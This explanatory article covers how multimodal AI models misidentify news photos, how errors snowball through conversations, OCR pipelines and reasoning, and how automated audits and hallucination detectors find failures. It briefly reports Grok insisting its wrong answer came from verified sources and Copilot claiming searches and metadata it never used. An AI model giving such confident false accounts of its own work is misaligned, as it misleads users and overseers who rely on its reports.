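In early August 2025, people on the social network X asked its built-in chatbot, Grok, where a photograph of a starving girl came from. Grok identified her as Amal Hussain, a seven-year-old in Yemen, and dated the picture to October 2018. In fact she was Mariam Dawwas, aged nine, and Omar al-Qattaa of the news agency AFP had photographed her in Gaza City on August 2, 2025.

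*Grok, is that Gaza?* (Orsini and Mahieddine, 2025), an AFP report, describes what happened when users challenged Grok's claim that the photo was from Yemen. Grok replied, "I do not spread fake news; I base my answers on verified sources." It eventually acknowledged the error, but repeated it the next day. People shared the wrong answer widely and accused Aymeric Caron, a French lawmaker who had posted the photo, of spreading disinformation.

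Grok mistook the girl in the photograph for a different girl, and the wrong name, age, country and date all followed from that error.

The model can repeat an error after being corrected because the correction changes only the text of that conversation. A new conversation uses the same trained model and doesn't include the correction unless the software happens to find it in a search.

Grok had already said that another of al-Qattaa's Gaza photographs was taken in Yemen in 2016, and the German broadcaster DW found that it had said a third picture from Gaza was taken in Iraq in 2014. Le Chat, a chatbot from the French company Mistral, also answered Yemen when AFP asked it about the photo of Mariam Dawwas. Both models may have learned to associate famine with Yemen. But Grok's answer had spread widely online by then, so Le Chat could also have found it through a search.

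### Describing a photograph and finding its origin

A model could describe this picture perfectly, as a very thin girl in a woman's arms, and still fail to identify where it was taken. If the visible details fit Gaza and Yemen equally well, the answer depends only on the model's prior, and a better vision encoder wouldn't help. The photo was also only days old, so no model could have learned its origin in training.

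The answer had to come from outside the picture. Reverse image search tools, such as Google's and TinEye's, reduce a picture's colours, shapes and textures to a digital fingerprint and look for matches in a database. Chatbots mostly describe the picture in words instead and then search for those words, according to *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos*, a *Columbia Journalism Review* article about a 2025 test by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism. One version of ChatGPT mistook a kitchen damaged by an earthquake in Morocco for one shelled in Ukraine, because "photo of partially collapsed ceiling in kitchen" fits both.

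The Tow Center showed seven chatbots, counting two versions of ChatGPT separately, ten news photographs by professional photojournalists and asked whether each was real and what its location, date and source were. Only 14 of 280 queries (5%) produced the right location, date and photographer. GPT-5 got all three right just over a quarter of the time. If each chatbot got an equal share of the queries, GPT-5 accounts for about 11 of the 14 successes and the other six chatbots for three. GPT-5 sometimes seemed to run a real reverse image search, which may explain its lead.

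In several cases one wrong conclusion led to others:

- **Flooding in Valencia:** Grok noticed the Spanish-style number plate and the architecture, but gave too much weight to a shirt that read "Venice Beach" and placed the flood in Venice, Italy. It had read the shirt correctly.
- **Pope Leo at the Vatican:** Most of the chatbots recognised the place but took him for an earlier pope, usually Francis, and so got the date and photographer wrong.
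- **Destruction in Gaza:** GPT-5 didn't find the photo in its search, concluded that no news outlet had published it, and decided that it was AI-generated. A Reuters photographer had taken it.

The chatbots identified the location correctly most often, the date less often and the photographer least often. When they got the location wrong, they often got the date and photographer wrong too. Some of that pattern reflects how hard each task is, because a photograph of a street contains clues to where the street is but rarely to who took the picture.

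Models do better when the clues are in the picture. The investigative group Bellingcat tested 24 models on working out where its staff's holiday photos were taken. Google's AI Mode did best, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. The models didn't have to identify the photographer or the date.

Misidentified news pictures were still common in 2026. *Iran, Pakistan, Kabul?* (Chandra, 2026) documents three conflicting origins that Grok gave for one video of a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Grok also contradicted the Spanish news agency EFE by placing the agency's images in Kabul in 2021. El Mostrador's *El día que la agencia EFE salió a desmentir a Grok* (2026) quotes two explanations that Grok gave afterwards. Grok first attributed the error to its visual analysis, and then to a reverse image search that had matched similar ruins. Neither explanation is good evidence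 of the cause, because a model's account of its own workings is also generated text. In the Tow Center's test, Copilot claimed to have used three reverse image search engines and metadata that the file didn't contain, and it attributed a photo of an earthquake in Myanmar to "John Smith" in Moscow.

A false caption may have caused another error. Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026) describes a video posted on X with a caption that placed the fire in Tel Aviv. Grok repeated the claim. One incident can't show whether the caption was responsible, but researchers can test this by comparing a model's answers to the same question with and without the false caption.

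### A false description earlier in the conversation

Zhong, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models*, did this with 4,973 questions about photographs. For each question, they had ChatGPT write a detailed description of the photo that supported a particular wrong answer. They inserted it into the conversation as if the model had written it, and then asked the question. They also asked the question alone, after an accurate description, and after an unrelated exchange of similar length. The table shows the share of correct answers:

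| Model | Question alone | After unrelated exchange | After accurate description | After false description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 71.2% | 65.4% | 89.3% | 15.0% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 77.9% | 74.6% | 87.8% | 20.0% |
| CogVLM | 75.2% | 74.7% | 93.2% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4V | 60.5% | – | – | 52.0% |

The models had the photo every time. The unrelated exchange did little harm, so the length of the conversation wasn't the problem. The accurate description helped a great deal, which shows that these models relied on earlier text whether it was right or wrong. This reliance can be reasonable, since a model's earlier descriptions are usually more right than wrong.

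After the false description, LLaVA-1.5 gave the planted wrong answer to 78.2% of the questions it answered correctly when they were asked alone. Zhong and colleagues call this share a flip rate, though it doesn't measure how often answers change with the wording of a question.

GPT-4V's accuracy dropped only a little because new correct answers offset part of its losses. It lost 27.7% of the answers it had got right when the questions were asked alone, which would have lowered its accuracy to 43.7%. But it also gained about eight points on questions it had failed alone, so it scored 52.0%. Refusals may explain these gains, since it had declined to answer about 12% of the questions when they were asked alone.

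ChatGPT wrote these descriptions to support one specific error, so they may be more misleading than a model's natural mistakes. In a smaller preliminary test, the researchers used three models' own hallucinations. On questions the models could answer alone, more than 59% of their answers then agreed with the hallucination. These figures describe what happens when a user asks about something the model has already got wrong, not how often users do so.

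Zhong and colleagues also propose a remedy, which scores each possible next word twice:

new score = α × score without the conversation + (1 − α) × score with it

Both scores use the photo and the question. The software raises α when the photo changes the answer a lot, so the model can still use earlier text when the question is about the conversation itself. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy after a false description rose from 15.0% to 32.8%, still less than half its accuracy with the question alone.

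### Six questions in a row

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *MM-Snowball*, extended the conversations to six turns and tested newer models. The early questions are about what is in the picture. The third assumes something false, such as "Why is the dog running?" when there is no dog. The fourth refers back to the false detail with a word like "it", and the fifth asks for a conclusion based on it. The sixth tells the model to look closely at the image again. GPT-5 judged the answers in 2,000 conversations:

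| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Turn 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 65.1% | 37.5% | 61.3% | 59.5% | 65.2% | 76.4% |
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 39.0% | 46.7% | 51.9% | 49.4% | 77.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3% | 35.0% | 51.0% | 24.3% | 10.6% | 74.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.7% | 34.0% | 51.5% | 13.9% | 5.1% | 72.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 61.4% | 31.6% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 33.1% |

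Gemini and Qwen3-VL rejected the false assumption about half the time when it first came up, but rarely did so two turns later. Kimi K2.5's rejection rate hardly fell, so such a drop isn't inevitable.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that the text of the conversation gradually suppresses visual information, which the model can recover when told to look again. The recovery shows that the information was still available. But each turn asks a different question, and the main results, unlike Zhong and colleagues', don't include the same questions asked alone. Accuracy fell sharply at turn 2, before the false assumption was introduced, perhaps only because that turn asks about finer details. Nine of the eleven models also did better at turn 6 than at turn 1, so the last question may be easier, or the instruction to look again may hint that something was wrong.

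The remedy from the earlier study barely helped here, raising Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy at turn 5 from 3.15% to 3.30%. Jiang and colleagues' method raised it to 3.50%, a gain of seven conversations in 2,000.

### Errors in written reasoning

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, so an error in those steps can lead to an error in the answer even when the user has said nothing misleading. In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models*, Ma, Suo and colleagues (2026) found a correlation above 0.96 between the rates of hallucination in the reasoning and answers of one such model, R1-Onevision-7B. Excluding attention to the instructions, the model gave less than 4% of its attention to the image while writing its answer, and nearly all the rest to its reasoning.

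A correlation this high doesn't prove that the reasoning causes the errors, because a cluttered photo could cause both. A later experiment is better evidence. The researchers found that speculative steps contained about five times as many hallucinations as ordinary ones. They then made the model favour words with a clearer link to the image during those steps, which cut its rate of hallucinated captions by 30%.

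Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through the Chain*, found that when a model's reasoning contained a hallucination, most answers did too, though a fair number did not. When the reasoning contained none, the answer almost never did. Writing out the steps does not necessarily reduce hallucination, since two reasoning models hallucinated more than Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a comparison model without explicit reasoning.

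Early errors matter in sequences of images too. *Mitigating Behavioral Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Models for Sequential Images* (2025) reports that disturbing the first 10% of the frames increased hallucinations the most. However, not every error results from an earlier one. *Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination* (2025) attributes roughly 16% of 200 manually checked hallucinations to poor perception, 20% to faulty reasoning and 10% to both, leaving more than half unexplained.

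### Misread pages in a retrieval system

An error can also pass from one program to another. Many companies let staff ask questions about large collections of scanned documents using retrieval-augmented generation (RAG):

1. OCR software converts the pages to text.
2. The system cuts the text into passages.
3. A search program, the retriever, finds the passages that best match a question.
4. A language model answers from those passages, usually without seeing the original page.

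Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *OCR Hinders RAG*, built a test called OHRBench to measure how much damage the first step does to the later ones. It has 8,561 page images from textbooks, contracts, newspapers and other documents, with 8,498 questions about them. Human annotators corrected the text of every page, so the researchers could run the same system on correct text and on OCR output. The scores are out of 100 and measure how much of the needed passage the retriever found, and how closely the answers matched the right ones:

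| Text used | Retrieval | Answers when given the right page | Answers from the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected by people | 70.0 | 43.9 | 36.1 |
| Read by Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 59.2 | 37.5 | 31.1 |
| Read by MinerU (pipeline) | 50.1 | 36.7 | 30.0 |

Even with the best OCR system, the final score was 14% lower than with correct text. The OCR systems are old by 2026, and the language models that wrote the answers were small. Most of the missing points don't come from OCR errors, since the score was only 36.1 even with correct text.

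With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, retrieval and answering each kept 85% of their scores, and the whole system kept 86%. If the two losses had multiplied, it would have kept only 72%. One likely reason is that the same misreading causes both failures. If the OCR garbles a table, the retriever can't find it and the language model couldn't have used it anyway, but the system gets only one question wrong.

The scores also differ widely between tasks, which the average doesn't show. On questions that required joining paragraphs in the right order, Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 8.8, MinerU 17.8 and the corrected text 18.7. On chart questions, Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 19.0, MinerU 9.3 and the corrected text 32.9.

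Zhang and colleagues distorted the page images and ran three OCR systems on them to vary the severity of the errors. Severe errors cut the performance of most retrievers and language models by nearly half. A larger language model answered correctly despite OCR errors on 3.5% more of the questions, possibly because it inferred the intended words from context.

Searching the page images directly would avoid the OCR step. *Lost in OCR Translation?* (2025) compares this approach with OCR-based search. A model that answers from the retrieved image still has to read it, so a misreading can occur when it answers rather than before the search.

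### Twenty fields on one form

Suppose that a model reads each field of a form correctly 95% of the time and the form has 20 fields. If the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one field makes a mistake in another neither more nor less likely, the chance of a perfect form is

0.95²⁰ = 0.358, or about 36%

To get 95% of forms entirely right, the model would need to read 99.74% of fields correctly.

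If errors aren't independent, we can infer very little about whole forms from the 95% figure. The same accuracy per field could mean that every form has exactly one error and none is perfect, or that one form in 20 is wrong in every field and the other 95% are perfect.

Errors that come from the same language prior tend to cluster. Suppose a customer named Jonson fills in a form with his name, his email address and the name on his bank account. A model that expects "Johnson" may add the "h" in all three places. Independent errors would probably make the fields inconsistent, which a clerk or a simple program could notice. Here the fields match, so the error goes unnoticed until the bank rejects the payment.

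In the six-turn conversations, GPT-5 was right 46.7%, 51.9% and 49.4% of the time on turns 3 to 5. If its errors were independent, it would have got all three turns right in 11.9% of conversations, but it did so in 23.3%. Some of the difference may come from variation between pictures rather than from one error causing the next. Either way, multiplying the averages underestimates how often the model gets all three right.

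When an agent works by reading screenshots and clicking, a misreading can also change what it sees next. If it misreads a date and opens the wrong booking, the next screen shows that booking. The task then fails even if the agent reads every later screen accurately.

### Asking the same model again

A natural safeguard is to have a model read the form twice and send any disagreement to a person. How well this works depends on how often the second reading repeats the first one's mistakes. The following figures are invented, and treat the 20 fields as independent to keep the comparison simple:

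| Second reading | Fields with an undetected error | Forms with none |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 36% |
| Same model, which repeats 80% of its errors | 4% | 44% |
| Independent reader, also 95% accurate | at most 0.25% | at least 95% |

With sampling off, asking the model the same question again produces the same answer, so it doesn't help catch an error. Rewording the question helps a little, as the tests on ordinary photographs showed, but agreement between the answers is weak evidence that they are correct, because every wording may trigger the same mistaken expectation.

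Starting a new conversation can help when the error came from false text earlier in the old one, because it removes that text. LLaVA-1.5 answered 71.2% of Zhong and colleagues' questions correctly without the false description, but only 15.0% after it. Adding "Please answer the question based on the given image" to the same conversation lowered the score slightly, to 13.4%, although the newer models in Jiang and colleagues' test recovered when told to look again. But a new conversation doesn't change the model's language prior, as Grok's second Yemen answer suggests, and looking again can't reveal a location that isn't in the picture.

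Multimodal models can also be wrong when asked whether a picture is real. RNZ (2025) carried an AFP report about a fake protest image made with Google's Gemini. Both Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot identified it as genuine.

Different models don't always agree, so asking a second model is more useful than asking the same one again. In September 2026, Grok repeatedly called an altered photo from a White House dinner for Xi Jinping authentic, while ChatGPT and Gemini rejected it and Copilot cited insufficient evidence, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (2026). However, a month earlier, Full Fact (2026) had found that several models gave misinformation about fake content even after Full Fact's fact checks were online.

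The most useful checks don't depend on a language model's predictions. EFE confirmed its pictures of the school in Minab by matching them to a location on the map.

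## Automated audits that search for failures

Comparing one model's answers with another's can also uncover failures that nobody thought to test for. Most of the experiments above began with a researcher's idea of what might go wrong, such as an extra leg or a missing chart. An audit is a planned search for failures with a stated method, sample and way of scoring, and a model can do part of the searching. *Differences That Matter* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes AuditDM, which trains one vision-language model to find the weak points of another.

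### How AuditDM trains an auditor

The auditor starts as an ordinary Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters. Training repeats these steps:

1. The auditor receives a picture and writes a question about it, a caption for a slightly different picture, or an editing command.
2. An image generator follows the caption, or an editing program follows the command.
3. The target model answers a question about the original or altered picture. So do several reference models from the PaliGemma 2, Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL families, which don't include the target.
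4. A judge compares the target's answer with the one the reference models agree on. The score is 1 if the meanings differ and 0 if they match.
5. Reinforcement learning makes the auditor more likely to produce questions and pictures like those that scored 1.

The last step compares each attempt with others in the same group:

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose that two of eight attempts cause a disagreement. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the auditor learns nothing from them.

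A disagreement could also come from a meaningless question or a badly drawn picture. Liu and colleagues assume that a question makes sense if the reference models agree on its answer, and that the target is rarely right when all of them are wrong. To test this, they checked 1,000 disagreements by hand. The target had failed in 81.3%, both answers were acceptable in 11.5%, and the picture didn't contain the answer in 7.2%. These add up to 100%, which leaves no cases where the target was right and the reference models were wrong. Either that never happened or the researchers counted those cases as ambiguous.

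In a separate test on PaliGemma2-3B, the trained auditor exposed an error in 91.1% of 20,000 attempts, compared with 21.4% for an untrained auditor that was only prompted to ask difficult questions. The 91.1% is hard to reconcile with the manual check, in which almost a fifth of disagreements weren't failures. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 supplied the correct answers for this test, and people rechecked only disagreements, so some ambiguous questions may have counted as errors. Neither figure measures how often the model fails in ordinary use, because the auditor deliberately searches for errors, as OpenAI's red teamers did with GPT-4V.

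### Naming the weaknesses

Gemma 3 summarises the cause of each failure and assigns it to a category, turning thousands of failures into a readable list. Liu and colleagues used this to compare two sizes of PaliGemma 2 on new questions about unaltered photos. The 3-billion-parameter model did worse than the 28-billion-parameter model at reading clocks, comparing sizes, recognising actions and answering questions that need knowledge of the world. The larger model did worse at counting and at recognising colours and emotions, and it hallucinated more.

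The auditor also found small edits that changed the larger model's answer but not the smaller one's, even though the edited objects were irrelevant to the question. These are selected examples, so they don't show which model is more robust overall.

A category such as "counting" is one model's untested explanation of why another model failed. A model could fail on a picture of six overlapping grey birds because it can't count or because it can't separate the birds. Testing the label would require new pictures that vary only the number of birds.

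### Retraining on the failures

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned PaliGemma2-3B separately for several tasks, once with the original training data and once with an equal amount of auditor-generated data added. The 28-billion-parameter model had only the original data:

| Test | 3B, original data | 3B, with auditor's data | 28B, original data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI2D (diagrams) | 76.0 | 85.3 | 84.6 |
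| ChartQA (charts) | 54.0 | 63.8 | 61.3 |
| DocVQA (documents) | 73.6 | 77.5 | 76.1 |
| OK-VQA (outside knowledge) | 64.1 | 69.2 | 70.6 |

They also retrained Gemma3-4B on general data. Its score on MMBench, a broad test of visual questions, rose from 67.6 to 75.0 in the results table, though the paper's introduction gives 73.8. Training on the same images with questions from an untrained Gemma model raised the score only to 69.6, so most of the gain came from using the auditor. Its choice of hard questions may not be the only reason. If the reference models supplied the answers, Gemma3-4B could also have improved by learning from their better answers.

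Retraining did little to reduce the kind of hallucination measured by POPE, the test of present and absent objects, where the score rose only from 85.1 to 85.5. The results tables report benchmark scores but not how often each named weakness occurred before and after retraining, so they don't show which weaknesses it repaired.

Generating whole new pictures worsened results on AI2D, a test of diagram understanding, probably because the generator couldn't draw accurate diagrams. The researchers report the same difficulty with dense text. Editing existing pictures raised the AI2D score of a lower-resolution version of PaliGemma2-3B from 74.7 to 76.3, while new questions alone raised it to 78.2. For a system that reads forms, editing real forms therefore looks more promising than generating new ones. The computing time AuditDM needs may put off small organisations. For Gemma3-4B, training the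 auditor and generating the data took 92 hours on 16 H100 processors.

### MultiMon and inputs that an encoder confuses

An older system, MultiMon, reverses the comparison. AuditDM gives several models the same input and looks for different answers, while MultiMon gives one encoder different inputs and looks for results that are nearly the same. Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023), in *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*, used it on the part of CLIP that encodes text:

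1. The software compares every pair of sentences in a collection. It keeps the 150 pairs that CLIP represents most alike, provided that a text-only encoder represents them differently.
2. GPT-4 looks for patterns in the pairs and describes each one, such as ignoring the difference between "a few" and "many".
3. GPT-4 writes new pairs that fit each description, and the software checks whether CLIP confuses those too.

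The third step tests the descriptions, which AuditDM doesn't do with its summaries. A description that produces few new failures was probably wrong or too vague. GPT-4 found 14 patterns, and for 12 of them CLIP confused at least half the new pairs. Without the 150 examples, the language models named only two of the 14 patterns, so they weren't just repeating known weaknesses of CLIP.

Tong and colleagues then gave new pairs to systems that make pictures from text. At least one picture was wrong for 80% of the pairs, compared with 20% when the search had started from random pairs. This doesn't show that models answering questions about pictures would fail on the same sentences. *Eyes Wide Shut?* later used the same principle to find image pairs that test such models.

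MultiMon works without correct answers from other models, but it can only find pairs that the text-only encoder distinguishes. If both encoders encode "a few" and "many" the same way, the search discards the pair.

### Errors that all the models share

AuditDM can't detect an error when the target and all the reference models make the same one. If every model says that a five-legged dog has four legs, they agree, so the score is 0 and training steers the auditor away from such pictures. The five leading models in Vo and colleagues' test nearly always made this mistake, so such agreement may be common.

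Research on text questions suggests how often models share errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. An audit that looked for disagreements between two such models would miss about 60% of the questions both got wrong.

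More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies, so better reference models don't necessarily remove the blind spot. Models from the same company also tended to agree more. PaliGemma 2 and Gemma 3 both come from Google, which makes them less independent as references for each other. When one of Meta's vision-language models and a related text-only model were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 97% of the time, which suggests that a model can inherit a lot from its language component.

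Majority voting doesn't solve the problem either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote didn't always select the correct answer.

The most reliable way to find an error that models share is to know the right answer independently of them. For example, someone who adds a fifth leg to an animal in a picture knows that the correct count is five.

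### Automatic detectors of false captions

Checking captions by hand is slow, so researchers often use other models as error detectors. *HalDec-Bench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) tested how reliable these detectors are. People labelled about 104,300 sentences from machine-written captions as correct or incorrect, and set aside sentences they couldn't judge. Each detector then received one sentence at a time with its image and rated how well the two matched, from 0 to 100.

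The researchers summarise the ratings with AUROC, the chance that a random correct sentence gets a higher rating than a random incorrect one. Guessing gives 50%. The columns show which model wrote the captions:

| Detector | ShareGPT4V | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85.2% | 80.7% | 75.8% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5 | 85.4% | 72.3% | 69.8% | 60.4% |
| Llama 4 (400B) | 81.1% | 71.9% | 65.1% | 53.0% |
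| GPT-4o | 75.8% | 58.2% | 55.9% | 58.9% |

Detectors did well on captions from the older ShareGPT4V but poorly on those from Gemini 3 Pro, where no detector in the study exceeded 62.2%. Better models make fewer and subtler mistakes, so a detector that worked on captions from an older model may be almost useless when the captions come from a newer one.

Saito and colleagues also found that detectors struggle with their own captions and attribute this to a preference for their own output. Gemini 3 Pro scored 54.2% on its own captions, but this is weak evidence for such a preference because most other detectors did about as badly on them. A simpler explanation for some of the effect may be that models repeat their mistakes. If a model misjudged which way a dog was facing when it wrote the caption, it is likely to misjudge it again when it checks.

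Detectors also gave higher ratings to sentences from the beginning of a caption, correct or not, even though the detectors received each sentence separately. Opening sentences tend to be general, which may make them sound more plausible. The detectors were particularly bad at spotting errors in directions and numbers, which vision-language models often make.

When false sentences are rare, a detector's false alarms can make an audit greatly overstate the error rate. Saito and colleagues give an error rate of 6.5% for one of the best captioning models, which their paper identifies as GPT-5 in one passage and Gemini 3 in another. If a detector caught 70% of false sentences and wrongly flagged 20% of true ones, then out of 1,000 sentences it would catch about 46 of the 65 false ones but also flag 187 of the 935 true ones. The audit would report an error rate of 23% instead of 6.5%, and about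 four out of five flagged sentences would be true.

If people have measured the detector's own errors, the audit can correct for them:

true rate = (flagged share − false alarms) ÷ (catch rate − false alarms) = (0.2325 − 0.20) ÷ (0.70 − 0.20) = 0.065

The correction works only if the detector's error rates stay the same on the new captions. The table suggests that they often won't, so an auditor needs to label a fresh sample by hand for each model.

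Bias can also inflate scores. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would give the same answer.

Averaging two detectors' ratings usually helped in *HalDec-Bench*. On GPT-4o's captions, a smaller Llama 4 model and GPT-5-mini reached 73.9% together, while the better of the two reached 69.7% alone. The two models must therefore have made some different errors.

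### Detectors that use a model's internal signals

Some detectors use signals from inside the model as it writes the caption, so they don't need a second model. Two such signals are SVAR, the attention a word gives to the image, and PAS, the attention it gives to earlier words in the caption. These detectors take little compute, but outsiders can't use them on models whose internal values aren't public.

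Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, compared seven detectors with a rule that ignores both the image and the words. It assumes that the later an object appears in a caption, the more likely it is to be invented. The labels came from CHAIR, the word-matching measure of invented objects, on 5,000 COCO photos. The figures are AUROC:

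| Signal | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position, relative to caption length | 84.6% | 74.2% | 72.7% |
| Attention to the image (SVAR) | 81.4% | 79.3% | 76.2% |
| Attention to earlier words (PAS) | 83.4% | 77.1% | 74.9% |
| Similarity to the image and prompt (GLSim) | 82.8% | 64.7% | 80.2% |

For LLaVA, position beat all seven detectors. For the two newer models, some of the internal signals clearly beat position, so those signals contain information beyond word order.

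To find out what the LLaVA detectors were responding to, the researchers deleted the sentences before an object's mention, which moved the mention closer to the start of the text. The detectors then rated the object as less likely to be invented. When the researchers instead replaced those sentences with text unrelated to the image, which kept the mention near its old position, the attention-based detectors' ratings hardly fell. Position explained an estimated 93% of the drop for SVAR and 98% for PAS. Zohrabi and colleagues had warned of the same problem in studies that link low attention to hallucination.

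When the researchers kept the caption but gave the model a blank grey image, the detectors SVAR and PAS worked almost as well as before, so the detectors can't have been checking the caption against the photo. When the researchers asked LLaVA to describe the smallest or least obvious objects first, invented objects appeared earlier in the captions and both detectors performed close to chance. A blind user might well make that request, since small details are easy to miss.

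The detectors based on internal signals outperformed simpler ones mainly on hallucinations that persisted with a blank image, which probably came from the language prior. They were not consistently better on errors that depended on the photo. Combining all the detectors with position reached an AUROC of 89% on LLaVA, so the weaker detectors still added useful information.

### A worked audit of a system that reads forms

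An insurer uses a vision-language model to read the amount claimed on repair forms. This example, including the results below, is invented. Auditors choose 400 of last month's forms at random and have two people transcribe the amounts independently. The auditors also turn off random sampling in the model's text generation.

**Accuracy.** The system reads 360 amounts correctly and 40 incorrectly, a failure rate of 10%. Another 400 forms would give a slightly different figure, and the usual 95% margin of error is

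1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 400) = 0.029

The failure rate is therefore 10% plus or minus 3 points. To halve the margin, the auditors would need 1,600 forms.

The testers ask for the amount on each of 400 forms in the original wording and four others, such as "How much is the customer claiming?" On 48 forms (12%), at least one answer differs from the answer to the original wording. The system read 360 forms correctly in the original wording, but 30 of those are among the 48, so it gives the right amount in every wording on only 330. The accuracy test missed this inconsistency. On another 22 forms, the system gives the same wrong amount in every wording, so comparing its answers doesn't reveal the error. The audit produces 2,000 answers, but the margin of error must be based on the 400 forms because five answers about the same form are not independent.

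The auditors send the same requests without the form images. The system reports a missing form 280 times and invents an amount 120 times (30%). The accuracy test can't reveal this failure because it included a form with every request. In real use, a failed upload could lead to a payment based on an invented amount. The auditors should also try a blank page and another customer's form, since Ahmed and colleagues found that a model trained to recognise blank images still accepted wrong images.

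**Unlikely values.** This audit makes two edited versions of each form, one with a common amount such as €120.00 and one with an unusual amount such as €127.03, and changes the itemised costs to match. People confirm that the new text is legible. Of 400 forms, the system reads the common amount correctly on 356 but the unusual amount on only 300. Traces of editing can't easily explain the gap because both versions were edited in the same way. In 70 of the 100 errors on unusual amounts, the system gives a more common amount, which suggests a language prior. Ordinary accuracy scores hide this problem because most real forms contain common amounts.

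| Check | Result | Estimate with 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 40 of 400 wrong | 10% ± 3 points |
| Five wordings | 48 of 400 changed | 12% ± 3 points |
| Image removed | 120 of 400 invented | 30% ± 4 points |
| Unlikely values | 100 wrong, against 44 for common values | 14 points worse ± 4 |

The last margin is calculated by assuming that the model got 64 forms right only with the common amount and 8 only with the unusual one. The auditors need these paired counts because both results come from the same forms.

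The margins account only for chance in which forms were sampled, not for mistakes in the transcriptions or a change in the forms, such as customers starting to send phone photos instead of scans. The margins also widen quickly for smaller groups. If 40 of the forms are handwritten and the system misreads 4, the failure rate for handwriting could be anywhere from about 3% to 24%. Even a perfect score on 400 forms is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.75%, or 750 errors in every 100,000 forms.

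### What developers' system cards report

OpenAI's cards for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 gave figures for one version of the image-removal check, in which charts are missing. Anthropic's summaries of more recent models are less specific. Anthropic lists multimodal tasks among the capability tests for Claude Opus 5 and describes hallucination in Claude Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6. That description gives no rate and doesn't separate images from text, so the insurer can't use it to estimate how often the model would invent an amount.

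The card for Claude Mythos Preview separates "factual" from "input" hallucinations, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary. The "input" category sounds closer to the image-removal check, but the name alone doesn't show that it includes images.

Claims about hallucination can also concern factual recall rather than image description. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that Google's model had the best score, 54 on a scale from −100 to +100, on AA-Omniscience, which measures how reliably a model recalls facts.

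OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions, in a change log entry about alignment tests, that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. The insurer would have to test the model on its own forms, and retest whenever its supplier changed the model. That could be often, since TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight new models from four companies between November 9 and 18.
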